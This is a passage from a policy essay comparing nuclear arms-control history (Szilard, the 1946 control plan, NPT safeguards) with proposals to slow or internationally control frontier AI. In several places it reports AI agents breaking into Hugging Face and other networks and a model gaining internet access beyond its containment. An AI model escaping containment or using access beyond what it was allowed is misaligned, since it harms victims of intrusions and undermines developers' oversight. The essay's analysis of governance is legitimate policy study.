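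The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that works on AI risk, commissioned a study of Szilard by Katja Grace to see what his efforts could teach people worried about AI, and introduced it in *New report* (2015). By Hatz's summary, Grace found limited or ambiguous success at best, though Szilard's efforts probably helped bring about the later censorship.

Szilard asked physicists not to publish, but did not ask them to stop work. His campaign is therefore a precedent for keeping a technology from a rival, as chip export controls are meant to do, and only indirectly a precedent for restraint. AI companies already keep many of their best methods secret for commercial reasons, and this secrecy does not slow their own work.

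### The race against a German bomb

The scientists who started the Allied bomb projects mostly wanted to deter Hitler. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls told the British government that no shelter would protect people from a German atomic bomb, and that the best reply would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". Frisch later said the idea was fairly obvious, so German scientists were very probably working on it too.

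In June 1942 Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015) explains in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that Compton had no intelligence to support this, and that the warning helped his case for speeding up the work. German scientists did know roughly what the Americans knew. But they judged that a bomb would take an immense effort, and their government gave the work a lower priority that year, just as the Americans moved from research to production.

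The Allies learned this gradually. The table combines Wellerstein's account of the intelligence with Ord's figures for the American programme.

| Date | What the Allies believed about Germany | The American programme |
|---|---|---|
| June 1942 | Compton fears German bombs in 1943 | Moving from research to production |
| End of 1943 | British intelligence concludes that the German work is going nowhere | About to enter its most expensive year |
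| June 1944 | The US secretary of war describes the race to congressmen in the past tense | Employment peaks at about 125,000 |
| November 1944 | Samuel Goudsmit, who led the scientific search in liberated Europe, finds that Germany has no bomb and is unlikely to get one soon | 1944 accounts for 51 percent of all spending up to August 1945 |
| May 1945 | Germany surrenders | Two months from the first test |

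The United States spent most of the bomb project's money after British intelligence had concluded that there was no race. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, agreed in January 1944 that a German weapon was unlikely, but he would not rely on that judgment while any doubt remained. It is nearly impossible to prove that a secret project does not exist, and a German bomb would have been so terrible that even a small doubt seemed to justify continuing.

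### Rotblat's departure and the Franck report

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944. Once it was clear that Germany was not in the race, he wrote, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". Wellerstein says that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos, and notes that he may have had other reasons.

In an interview published by the National Security Archive, Rotblat later tried to explain why the others stayed. He said some had come so far that they wanted to see whether their calculations worked, and thought they might leave after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed with him but feared for their careers, according to *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009).

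These scientists were now building a weapon for use against Japan, which had no atomic bomb for the United States to deter. In June 1945 Szilard and several colleagues in Chicago produced the Franck report, named after the physicist James Franck. It warned that a surprise attack on Japan could start an arms race. Many scientists wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb peacefully first, according to the Nuclear Museum. Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton considered the idea for the government and reluctantly concluded that no demonstration would make Japan surrender.

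In July, Szilard and 69 others petitioned Truman not to use the bomb until Japan had been given detailed surrender terms and a chance to accept them. The petition never reached him. It had gone through James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who had already told Szilard that Congress would want to know what its two billion dollars had bought.

### Whether the United States is racing an imagined opponent

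One lesson for AI is that people can race against an opponent they have overestimated, and keep going after they learn of their mistake. Einstein, who signed Szilard's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, said after the war that he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb.

The second half of this lesson is stronger than the first. Wellerstein thinks the fear was reasonable until 1942, and Ord thinks racing was a sensible way to make sure Hitler did not have the only bomb. The mistake was having no rule for when to stop. Better intelligence might not have slowed the race. Ord points out that if Germany had known in 1942 how serious the American programme was, it would very likely have expanded its own.

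China is a real competitor in AI. In late 2026 the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. This is much easier to establish than German progress was, because Chinese developers release many of their models openly and anyone can test them. The comparison covers only released models, and the leading American companies have stronger ones that they have not released.

But a company can sell good AI models without planning to build superintelligence, and test scores don't show whether the Chinese government has a crash programme to build it. The United States is therefore closer to its position in early 1942 than in 1944, with a capable rival whose intentions it does not know. This uncertainty may justify some precautions, but it is also important to decide in advance what evidence would justify slowing down, which Groves never did.

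### Whether a democracy must get there first

Some people draw the opposite lesson, that the United States was right to race and should do it again. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional commission, called for a Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people across all intellectual work. A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses AI and government data to speed up scientific research. In his order, he compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but speeding up science with AI does not require a race to superintelligence.

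The case for racing holds even if Germany was not close to a bomb, because it would have been catastrophic for Hitler to be the only leader with one, and guarding against that cost little. Ord calculates that the whole programme cost as much as nine days of American war spending. An authoritarian government that alone had superintelligence might be just as dangerous, and harder to remove.

A technological lead can also be short. Soviet spies obtained thousands of pages of documents and probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by one or two years. Ord estimates that key ideas leaked between two months and two years after each breakthrough, despite the security at Los Alamos. He concludes that AI developers cannot race ahead first and work on safety afterwards, because their rivals would be close behind. Racing can also help a rival, as it did when the Americans, trying to beat Germany, did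 much of the Soviet Union's research for it.

AI does not lack money either. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 percent of US national income at its peak, equivalent to about $125 billion a year today, and technology companies have already committed far more than that to data centres. A government project could add secrecy and central control. Central control would at least give one person the power to stop the project, though nobody used that power to stop the Manhattan Project in 1944.

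### Voluntary restraint by AI companies in 2026

In summer 2026 AI developers began to discuss restraint in terms similar to Szilard's. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, compared a coming "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

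Gao had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement of 28 July from more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies. They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but did not promise to slow down, as Fortune (2026) reported. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

On 12 September Amodei went further and called on AI companies to slow development, writing that "fully addressing the risks requires even more prudence" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*). He proposed independent safety evaluations, common standards and global coordination (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Urges AI Industry To Slow Down*). Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, backed him. Altman did too, writing that "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI had been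 discussing this for weeks (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*).

OpenAI also paused work on its own. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it did so because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. When training resumed, the models had no live internet access.

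| Attempt | Who had to hold back | What they stood to lose | Whether others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939 | Groups in New York and Paris | Credit and research money | Yes, but only after a paper had appeared |
| Fission papers, 1940 | American physicists | Little, since they kept their priority | Yes, because editors saw each paper first |
| OpenAI's pauses, 2026 | OpenAI | Days or weeks of progress | Mostly by trusting OpenAI |
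| Amodei's call, 2026 | All frontier developers | Customers, investors and any lead over China | Not without the evaluations he proposed |

OpenAI could pause because it needed nobody else's agreement, had a specific fault to fix, and stopped only briefly. A company with a lead of several months can stop for eleven days and still be ahead, but it could not stop for a year unless its competitors did too. The pauses are evidence that a developer will stop to repair its own containment, but much weaker evidence that it would stop because its next model might be too capable.

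Amodei's call faces the problem that defeated Szilard's first plan, with more parties and far more money involved. Each company might prefer a general slowdown to a general race, but would gain most by continuing while the others slowed down. This is the prisoner's dilemma in Axios' headline. Joliot-Curie similarly worried about losing credit and funding to anyone who published first. Companies would also find it harder than he did to check whether rivals were holding back, because outsiders can't see a training run the way they can see a published paper.

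Amodei has one advantage over Szilard, which is that he runs one of the leading companies. The French might have taken Szilard's plan more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had proposed it. Two of Amodei's main rivals publicly agreed with him almost at once. But they gave up nothing by agreeing, and none of the three measures he proposed itself limits training.

Restraint worked in 1940 because every paper had to pass a review. The nearest equivalent for AI would be an outside body that approves large training runs. According to The Decoder, rules that Anthropic has proposed would go part of the way by requiring large developers to hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them and to report serious security incidents within 15 days. These rules would let outsiders see more of the danger, but would not by themselves make any developer stop.

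Szilard had wanted the government to run his checkpoint, but in April 1940 an admiral attending the government's uranium committee suggested that the scientists censor themselves instead, and Breit's committee soon did. AI companies would find that harder because competition law may forbid rivals to agree to hold back a product, so "Pacing the Frontier" was probably right to turn to the government. But even an American checkpoint as effective as Breit's would not stop Chinese developers, just as Breit could not stop physicists in Germany.

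## The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy

In 1946 the United States offered to hand over its atomic plants, its knowledge and eventually its bombs to a world authority that would own every dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union refused, and within four years both countries were working on hydrogen bombs. Some people who want to restrain AI development see the plan as a model for placing superintelligence research in a single international project. According to Hatz, most scholars who study the plan for lessons about AI draw warnings from its failure.

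### Why the consultants rejected inspection

In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, then under-secretary of state, asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company in Tennessee, chaired the group. The others were Oppenheimer and three executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. They worked nearly full-time for seven weeks and produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which set out what people usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal plan.

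The Acheson–Lilienthal Report started from three premises that the United States, Britain and Canada had declared in November 1945: atomic weapons were more destructive than anything before them, there was no adequate military defence against them, and no country could keep a monopoly on them. The third was the most disputed, but it was also the best reason for Americans to accept the plan, because a country that expects to lose its lead anyway gives up less by sharing it. Acheson's committee seriously doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could build a bomb within five years, but the Soviet Union tested its first after three and a half.

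The consultants unanimously gave up on the obvious plan, a ban on atomic bombs enforced by inspectors, after trying to make it work. Most of the steps in developing nuclear power and bombs are the same, so inspectors would have to guess what a country intended. Guarding a single enrichment plant of the type at Oak Ridge would take an estimated 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists and probably even students were working. They would also need to know as much as the plant's operators, because they could not search for a kind of factory they did not know existed. Few people with that knowledge would want to spend their careers as auditors, and the consultants called the inspectors' motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Worst of all, a country that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a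 strong reason to cheat as well.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority, which would mine the world's uranium, enrich it, run the dangerous reactors and do any research on explosives. Countries and companies could still do safe work, such as using radioactive isotopes in medicine. A national enrichment plant would break the agreement whatever its purpose, so inspectors would no longer have to judge what it was for. The chance to do research could attract good scientists to the authority, and their work would keep it up to date. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If a government seized those on its own territory, everyone would know at once, and there would still be plants in other countries.

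The plan depended on the fact that nobody could make a bomb or a power station without uranium. The consultants admitted that if atomic energy could come from "clay or iron or some other common material", control would be vastly more difficult. They also predicted that nobody would be able to maintain fusion, the sun's source of energy, on Earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States exploded its first H-bomb six years later. The authority would still have had some control over H-bombs, because they need a fission bomb to set them off.

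### The order of steps

The United States would disclose its knowledge in stages, starting with only what other governments needed to judge the plan, then most of the remaining science, then industrial methods, and finally how to build a bomb. The authority would take over mines first, then factories, then explosives.

Acheson's committee calculated that the first disclosure might save as much as a year for a well-equipped country that could otherwise build a bomb in five. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* accepts, in its section on the transition, that any plan for international control would probably hasten the end of the American monopoly. Once the plan was in full operation, after "a period of years", the United States would have lost nearly all its advantages.

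This was a generous offer, but Acheson's committee pointed out that nothing in the plan required the United States to stop making bombs at the outset or at any particular time. The consultants also wanted a plan that would leave a nation such as the United States relatively secure if the arrangement collapsed. That would have reassured an American senator, but a Soviet reader could see that the Soviet Union would bear most of the risk of a collapse.

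### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the authority but added swift punishment for any country that broke the rules, and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. Acheson thought this added nothing to the treaty and would probably wreck any chance of Soviet agreement. If a great power seized the plants, the others would have to decide whether to fight it, and the voting rules would have little effect on that decision.

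Baruch also specified that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working and the members had agreed on punishments for violations.

Five days later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed nearly the opposite. Countries would sign a ban on making and using atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect. They would work out controls afterwards, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy, and it would have had no reliable way to find out whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

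Both governments continued their nuclear programs during the talks. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, and in August Truman signed a law that stopped Americans from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain. Soviet physicists started their first reactor on 25 December. Five days later, the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved little because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed periodic inspection of plants that would remain under national control, the arrangement that Lilienthal's group had rejected. It vetoed the majority's plan in the Security Council in June 1948.

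### Why the plan failed

One explanation for the plan's failure is that Stalin wanted a bomb and no terms would have changed his mind. He ordered a crash programme in August 1945, within weeks of Hiroshima, and kept it going throughout the negotiations. This is good evidence that he did not intend to rely on a treaty, but weaker evidence that he would have refused every treaty, because a government can build a weapon and bargain over it at the same time, as the United States was doing.

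Another explanation is that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues reached this conclusion in a 2025 study. The American documents support it, since they set no date for ending bomb production and openly stated the aim of keeping the United States relatively secure if the plan failed. But a Soviet government that had already decided to refuse would have made the same complaint, so the complaints alone are weak evidence for this explanation.

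*International Control of Powerful Technology*, a 2021 study of the plan by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, adds American causes. As Hatz summarizes it, early support faded because of growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic political manoeuvring. The consultants' report is a small example of the secrecy. They relied on facts they could not publish for security reasons, so they were asking other governments to judge the plan without all the evidence for it.

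These explanations are compatible. Stalin's determination probably mattered most, though Baruch's terms gave him an easy reason to refuse. Better terms might not have changed his mind, but they would have shown more clearly whether he was willing to negotiate.

### A numerical example of the bargain

Invented numbers can show why the order of steps caused so much trouble. Let an arms race be worth 0 to each side, and joint control 10. A side that keeps its word and finds out too late that the other has cheated loses 40. If a government puts the chance of being cheated in this way at *p*, the agreement is worth

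10(1 − *p*) − 40*p*,

which is above zero only if *p* is less than 20 percent.

The side that makes concessions first takes the greater risk, because the other side can watch before it gives anything up. Suppose the first side puts its chance of being cheated at 30 percent and the second puts its own at 5 percent.

| Plan | Value to the United States | Value to the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch: controls first, American bombs go last | 9.5 − 2 = +7.5 | 7 − 12 = −5 |
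| Gromyko: American bombs go first, controls later | 7 − 12 = −5 | 9.5 − 2 = +7.5 |

Each government accepts its own plan and rejects the other's, although both would prefer joint control to an arms race.

The side that is behind has a further reason to refuse the order of steps in Baruch's plan, even if it trusts the other side. An agreement can collapse without anybody cheating, for instance because a legislature refuses to fund it. The United States would then still have some bombs and know how to make more, while the Soviet Union would have lost the years it needed to catch up. Suppose each side gains 10 if joint control succeeds and loses 40 if the other cheats, and that in a collapse the Soviet Union loses 25 and the United States loses nothing. If the chance of a collapse is 30 percent and each side sees only a 5 percent chance that the other cheats, joint control succeeds 65 percent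 of the time. The plan is then worth 6.5 − 2 = +4.5 to the United States, but 6.5 − 2 − 7.5 = −3 to the Soviet Union.

It would help if each side gave up a little at a time, in matching steps. If being cheated then meant a loss of 8 instead of 40, a government that saw a 30 percent chance of it would still value the agreement at 7 − 2.4 = +4.6. Governments could have handed over bombs and mines in stages. Knowledge is harder to hand over this way, because a country cannot take back a secret once it has shared it. The Soviet Union had the same problem with its own secrets, since inspectors who visited its plants would learn where American bombers should aim.

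### What Zaidi and Dafoe conclude about powerful technologies

Zaidi and Dafoe find that between 1944 and 1951 leaders seriously discussed ideas that would normally have looked naive or extreme, including giving up a monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon. They attribute this openness to the bomb's spectacular effect and a general sense of crisis. They also warn that secrecy can badly damage deliberation inside a government and destroy the trust that cooperation needs.

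Their study shows that a shock can get a radical proposal onto the agenda. Advocates of restraint therefore have reason to prepare detailed plans in advance, because officials in 1946 had only weeks to write theirs. But the opportunity soon passed without an agreement. AI also may not produce the same kind of shock. Hiroshima made clear what the bomb could do, whereas people can explain away an AI incident as a security lapse that better engineering would fix.

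AI companies' commercial secrets and unreleased models make it harder for outsiders to judge the danger, but publishing everything would help less careful developers. The staged disclosure in the 1946 plan is a reasonable compromise. Developers could tell governments early what their models can do and how they tested them, and keep back how to build them until an agreement was in force.

### A single international project for superintelligence

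In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that closely resembles the Atomic Development Authority. It would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban all other advanced AI development and share the benefits, while narrower AI systems would remain unrestricted. The proposal leaves aside whether governments would agree to the ban. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who revive the 1946 idea, admit that it would require states to give up a great deal of sovereignty and has no modern precedent, as Hatz reports. But they argue that emerging technologies may need solutions on that scale. By contrast, an AI version of CERN, the European physics laboratory, would not restrain anyone unless it came with a ban on the same work elsewhere.

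The best idea in the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, giving one body a monopoly on the dangerous activity, also applies to AI. If only one body could carry out training runs above a certain size, any such run found elsewhere would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to judge whether the model's uses were safe or harmful. But this approach needs a scarce input that inspectors can track, as uranium was for bombs. Advanced chips come closest, but developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer of them, whereas the uranium needed for a bomb never fell so far that an ordinary mine owner could make one.

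Ownership is a bigger obstacle. Truman could offer the American plants to an authority because his government owned them. The US government does not own the leading AI models, the data centres or the companies, so it would have to buy them or force the companies to hand over their work. China would have to do the same with its developers. The companies' investors and customers would resist, and researchers might leave even if an authority took over the data centres.

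In one way, a bargain should be easier now. The United States had a monopoly in 1946, while the best Chinese models today are only months behind the best American ones, so neither country would have to ask the other to accept years of inferiority. If the agreement collapsed, the country that was behind would have less catching up to do, and the loss of 25 in the example would therefore be smaller.

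But the leader would have more to fear from a collapse than it did in 1946, because a government that left an AI project might take a copy of everything the project had built, while one that left the atomic authority could seize only the plants on its own soil. Spreading the data centres among several countries, as the consultants wanted to do with nuclear plants, would increase this risk unless each site held only part of a model.

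A joint project also would not by itself restrain development. Lilienthal's group wanted the authority to research explosives because they thought it had to be at least as inventive as anyone trying to evade it. An AI authority that followed this advice would work at the frontier and might build superintelligence itself. An international bomb could be stored safely, but an AI system might escape an international project's control as easily as a company's. Members would also have to trust whoever ran the project with more power than any of them had.

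The strongest argument for a single project is that, with no rivals, it could stop and lose only time, whereas a company that delays for a year risks losing to its competitors. That advantage disappears if others evade the ban on outside work, or if members join mainly to get the technology sooner. So a treaty for such a project should set a condition for going ahead, such as the scientific consensus that the Statement on Superintelligence calls for, before it funds any computers.

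### The September 2026 call for control of frontier AI

Governments are discussing something much more modest. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published an appeal after several AI systems had broken into real computer networks. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asks for three things:

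- Companies should develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation.
- Governments should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

The leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission had signed the call for frontier AI control when it was published. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, and the list remained open to new signatories. By early November, Finland's president and 32 other countries backed it, according to a Chinese translation of the Guardian's interview with Hinton in 虎嗅's *AI教父”最新警告：AI可能撕裂整个社会* (2026).

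The appeal would not limit what anyone may build, and the institution would not own anything. Its backers want roughly what Lilienthal's group rejected, which was to inspect national programmes but otherwise let them carry on as before. The group feared that a country would secretly break a ban on bombs. That objection is weaker here, because a country has much less reason to cheat on an agreement that lets it develop whatever it likes as long as somebody tests it. Without limits on development, however, testing would slow it only if a failed test had consequences, and the appeal does not say what those should be.

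The United States and China both declined to support it, Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme". He said he would not hold back a technology that he expects to matter more than the industrial revolution did. He also promised that the United States would win superintelligence, Revell (2026) reports in *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech*. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were due to brief the Security Council the next day, and Roytburg expected them to ask for nearly the opposite.

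In 1946 the United States led in atomic technology and proposed international control, which the Soviet Union refused. The United States now leads in AI and refuses international control, while most of the countries that support it have no frontier developer. The American position has changed partly because leaders hold different beliefs about technological leads. Acheson's committee expected the American monopoly to end whatever the United States did, so it looked for something to gain in exchange for it. Trump talks about AI as a race that one country can win. If he is wrong and China stays only months behind, the United States is passing up a good deal that it could negotiate while it is still ahead.

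Some companies have been more willing than the American government to make commitments. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies that signed a further statement on 9 November, among them Britain, France, Japan, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The developers promised to disclose known risks and to build mechanisms that can shut down models under their control, including during training. But Google, Meta, xAI and all Chinese developers did not sign, and the signatories set no capability level at which they would have to use the shutdown mechanisms. In 1946, governments could settle the matter among themselves, and no company took part in the negotiations.

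The backers of the September appeal, who include Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, could together ban the sale in their countries of models that have not passed independent tests. They would not need US consent, and few companies would want to lose all those customers. But the ban would not cover a model that a company trains in the United States or China and uses only for its own research, and an attempt at superintelligence would probably begin with such a model.

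## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the problem of checking compliance

Two decades after the 1946 plan failed, governments adopted an arrangement much like the one Lilienthal's group had rejected. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries own and run their nuclear plants, and international inspectors check that nobody diverts material from them to make bombs. People who want an international inspectorate for AI usually have this system in mind.

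### A bargain between unequal members

The treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested one before 1967. They promise to work towards disarmament. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspection of its nuclear industry. In return, it may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, with help from countries that are further ahead.

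The superpowers gave up very little under the treaty. In a study that Hatz summarizes, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that it became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other's weapons and both saw an advantage in keeping other countries from getting them. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until those powers share an idea of what stability would mean and see a benefit in holding back together.

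The NPT is a precedent for stopping the spread of a technology, but a poor one for stopping the countries that already have it from developing it further. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building warheads for years after they signed. An AI treaty modeled on the NPT might keep a dozen more countries from training frontier models while leaving the United States and China free to attempt superintelligence.

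The unequal terms have also caused lasting resentment. The members' conference in May 2026 ended in deadlock over Iran, after similar failures in 2015 and 2022 (Goodman, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, 2026). Many countries have joined a separate treaty, in force since 2021, that bans nuclear weapons outright. All the nuclear-armed states boycotted that treaty's first review conference (Associated Press, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 2026).

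### How inspectors account for nuclear material

Safeguards are the inspections and material accounting by which the IAEA checks that countries don't divert civil nuclear material to weapons. A treaty member without nuclear weapons has to declare all the material in its peaceful nuclear activities. Inspectors try to detect any diversion early enough for other governments to respond, and the risk of early detection is meant to deter countries from trying, as the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* explains.

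The accounting resembles a stocktake in a warehouse. For each period, inspectors work out

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The difference between the amount of nuclear material on record and the amount measured should be zero, apart from measurement errors. But at a plant that handles five tonnes of plutonium a year, much of it as liquid or powder, an error of only 0.2 percent would amount to 10 kilograms. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras, random visits and samples taken from the surroundings. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists tricks they look for, such as falsified records, dummy fuel assemblies, and material borrowed from another plant for the inspection.

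How often inspectors visit depends on two estimates. The first, the significant quantity, is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a country might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The second, the conversion time, is how long the country would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb if it had already built and tested everything else.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
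|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | As above | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

Inspectors should be able to detect a diversion of nuclear material in roughly the time it would take to turn that material into weapon components, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center. A store of plutonium metal therefore needs much more frequent checks than the fresh fuel at a power station.

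Not all experts accept these quantities. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. Under the current figure, a country might be able to take enough plutonium for a bomb without taking the amount inspectors look for. Budgets can therefore partly determine a technical threshold, and a threshold for AI would face the same pressure.

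### What the treaty has achieved

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the NPT recognizes five of them as nuclear-weapon states. Of the other four, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, while North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. South Africa built a small arsenal outside the treaty, dismantled it and then joined in 1991. North Korea is therefore the only country in more than half a century to have joined the NPT and gone on to build a bomb.

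That record is impressive, but the treaty is only part of the reason for it. Some members never wanted nuclear weapons, and others relied on an ally's. The shortage of fissile material also helped, because a country that wanted to make it quickly had to buy equipment from a few suppliers. Since the 1970s, groups of supplier countries have kept lists of nuclear goods that they will export only if the buyer accepts safeguards. The treaty and the shortage reinforced each other, so it is hard to say how well the treaty would have worked alone.

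Inspectors have also missed cheating. For years they concentrated on the material that countries declared, and they discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. Such discoveries led the IAEA to adopt a model Additional Protocol in 1997, under which countries provide more information and access so that inspectors can also look for undeclared work. With North Korea, the main problem was enforcement. Inspectors found in 1992 that its declarations about plutonium were inconsistent, but other governments never found a way of stopping its weapons programme that they were willing to use.

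The figures for 2024 show how much of the system still rests on declarations. The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. A table published by Japan's atomic energy agency, JAEA, gives the conclusions for the 182 countries that have to submit all their nuclear material to safeguards:

| IAEA's conclusion for 2024 | Countries |
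|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful use | 75 |
| Declared material remained in peaceful use | 92 |
| No conclusion | 15 |

The IAEA could therefore rule out secret nuclear work, as far as it ever can, in about two out of five countries. Many of the others have hardly any nuclear industry, so this is less worrying than it may seem. The 15 countries for which the IAEA drew no conclusion still use an outdated agreement meant for countries with very little nuclear material.

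The five recognized nuclear powers choose which of their plants to offer for inspection, and in 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards to material at ten selected facilities across the five countries. An AI treaty meant to restrain the leading countries would instead have to focus most of its inspections on the United States and China.

Using force to stop a nuclear programme can make it harder to inspect, as happened in Iran. The IAEA stopped its verification there when Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025 (IAEA, 2025), and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. By November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, but they were less certain than before the attacks where Iran's enriched uranium was. The IAEA's director general was still asking for access to the damaged sites and to the uranium stocks, whose status he said "needs urgently to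 be addressed".

### An IAEA for AI

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, proposed an international authority for AI similar to the IAEA. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also held up the IAEA as an example. The comparison doesn't settle what AI inspectors would look for. Nuclear inspectors have the fairly simple task of checking whether material is still where it should be. AI inspectors could check how developers contain their models, what the models can do, or how much compute went into them. Only limits on capability or compute would directly restrain development.

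In 2024, a group of scientists called for a body that would make governments adopt "model registration, disclosure, and tripwires" (Fortune, 2024). A tripwire is a capability level that triggers further action, so the plan's effect would depend on whether that action was a halt or just another test.

In an open letter on 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to set standards for keeping AI models that can carry out cyberattacks from escaping. Developers would at first isolate such models from outside networks and accept independent oversight. According to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), the body would also keep a registry of serious security incidents. Riehl's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) adds that developers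 would have to report every containment failure and that the reports would eventually become public.

A month earlier, six companies had agreed with the White House on voluntary safety measures, with no formal means of enforcement. The scientists thought voluntary promises were not enough. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, said the bloc's existing AI Act could deal with rogue systems. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has gone further than the scientists by suggesting a "technology stability board" that would regulate the testing and release of models as well as collect incident reports.

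LeCun did not sign the letter. He argues that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and not evidence that AI threatens human existence. He may be right about the cause, but engineers usually respond to repeated failures with common standards and a shared record of what went wrong, so someone who rejects Hinton's fears entirely could still support the proposal.

The registry would have the same weakness as safeguards before 1991 if it relied on developers to declare their own failures. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the victim detected the attack and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI revealed days later that its models were responsible, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. A less watchful victim might have missed the attack. The registry would be more reliable if it also took reports from victims and if inspectors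 could examine developers' logs.

Containment standards would slow a developer that could not meet them, but would not limit how capable a well-contained model could be. Someone can therefore support the letter without favouring restraint, though some supporters, like Hinton, also want a ban on superintelligence for now.

### A treaty against premature superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had commissioned the study of Szilard, went much further in 2025 by drafting a treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. The treaty relies on compute thresholds, chip monitoring and enforcement, each of which has a counterpart in nuclear safeguards.

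A compute threshold would do the job of the significant quantity. The idea of a conversion time carries over as well, as an invented example shows. Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, and that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The time a hidden cluster would need to break the limit is then

time = 10²⁶ ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴).

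| Hidden chips | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 8 years |
| 10,000 | about 290 days |
| 100,000 | about 29 days |

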